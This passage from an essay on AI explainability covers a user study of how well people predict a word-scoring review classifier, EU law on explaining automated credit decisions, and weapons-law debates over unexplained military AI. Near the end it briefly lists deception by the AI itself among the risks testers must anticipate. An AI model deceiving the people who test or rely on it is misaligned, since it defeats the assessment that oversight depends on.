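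The second experiment used a working program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for their words. It made systematic mistakes, such as handling "don't" differently from "do not". Another 200 participants each saw 20 examples, half of them misclassified, and then predicted how the program would classify new sentences. Some participants saw heat maps or bar charts of how much each word had contributed, and some could also try their own sentences. For 50 of the participants, the researchers added random noise to the word scores.

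Noise made participants' predictions clearly less accurate, because part of the program's behaviour was due to chance, but participants didn't report feeling less able to predict it. People who saw explanations as heat maps felt more able to predict the program than people who saw them as bar charts, although both displays contained the same information and neither group predicted significantly better.

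Across all 200 participants, the correlation between feeling able to predict the program and predicting it correctly was only 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Schuff and colleagues found that participants who felt more able to predict the program predicted it moderately better in a statistical model that also included trust, time spent and other factors. The simple correlation is too weak for developers to make much of this. In the same model, people who trusted the program more predicted it less accurately.

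A likely reason is that participants could tell whether a restaurant review was positive and may have assumed that the program would agree, whereas nobody has a prior opinion about whether an orange triangle belongs in class A. Schuff and colleagues compare this with the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a familiar object such as a zip until they have to explain it. If they are right, the illusion could be strong with chat assistants, which write about familiar subjects in ordinary language.

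The experiment tested a simple program, not a chat assistant, in short sessions with online workers from three countries. Each noise level had only 25 participants, so the experiment could have missed a small effect on their confidence. Schuff and colleagues chose a simple program because its word scores were certain to be faithful explanations. They don't claim that effects of the same size will appear in complex systems or after long use. But the result still shows that a user's confidence in her forecasts can't replace a test of them.

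### What the law asks of automated decisions

European law mostly requires explanations rather than measured predictability. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a 2023 ruling extended this to credit scores on which another company "draws strongly" when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

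In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that phrase means. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating very good credit, although the real assessment had treated her as not creditworthy. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that she needed the data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

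The Court of Justice of the European Union took a more practical view. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because she might not be able to understand it. It could be appropriate to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the further requirement that the explanation be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible".

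Suppose a scoring program requires 40 points and gives an applicant 37, and the company tells her that she would have received 42 if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. She can now check whether the company has the right date, object that the rule is unfair, or wait and apply again. She can also make a limited prediction about her next application. But she has learned nothing about how often the program refuses people who would have paid.

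The ruling and the argument for measured predictability therefore protect people in different ways. A company could give every applicant a clear and truthful explanation of a program that is hardly better than guessing. Excellent measurements of an opaque program would not stop a company from breaking the law if no applicant could find out how the program had used her data. The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful, which may be hard to establish if the score comes from a representation learned without labels. The company could list the purchases fed into the network but might be unable to say how they affected the score.

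Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, including those made by people with the help of AI. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment. If a decision significantly affects someone and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act, adopted in 2024, was generally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

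In war, an explanation after an attack can't help the people it killed. Moyes of Article 36 draws a parallel with the GDPR but argues that the user of a weapon should be able to explain, before activating it, which conditions will trigger it to use force. Article 36 wants states to prohibit weapons that users can't understand well enough to do this. By that standard, a weapon that changes its own targets after activation would be unacceptable.

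William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, is less certain that unexplained systems are unlawful. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), he asks whether a commander may use a system that passed its tests if nobody knows how it reaches its answers. The system may be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same logic could later produce disastrous results. The law prohibits indiscriminate attacks and requires that expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander probably could not comply without some forecast of what the weapon will do.

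Boothby accepts the objection that human soldiers make mistakes too, but suggests that people can usually identify, understand and learn from a human error, which may be impossible with an AI system. This is a reason to value explanation even where an automated system fails less often than a person, though it has to be weighed against the lives that the lower failure rate would save.

He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set thresholds that depend on a system's purpose and on what would happen if it failed. Commanders could then assume that the systems issued to them are lawful within the stated limits. These thresholds resemble the assurance levels for aircraft components and depend on the same kind of measurement. Boothby says that testers must have a complete list of everything that could make a system perform badly, including bias, hacking and deception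 by the AI itself, but nobody can complete that list if UNIDIR is right about known unknowns.

Boothby suggests that, on a scale from zero to ten, most uses of force would need a high score and a decision to use a nuclear weapon might need a ten. Testing alone could never justify a ten, as the 3/n rule shows.
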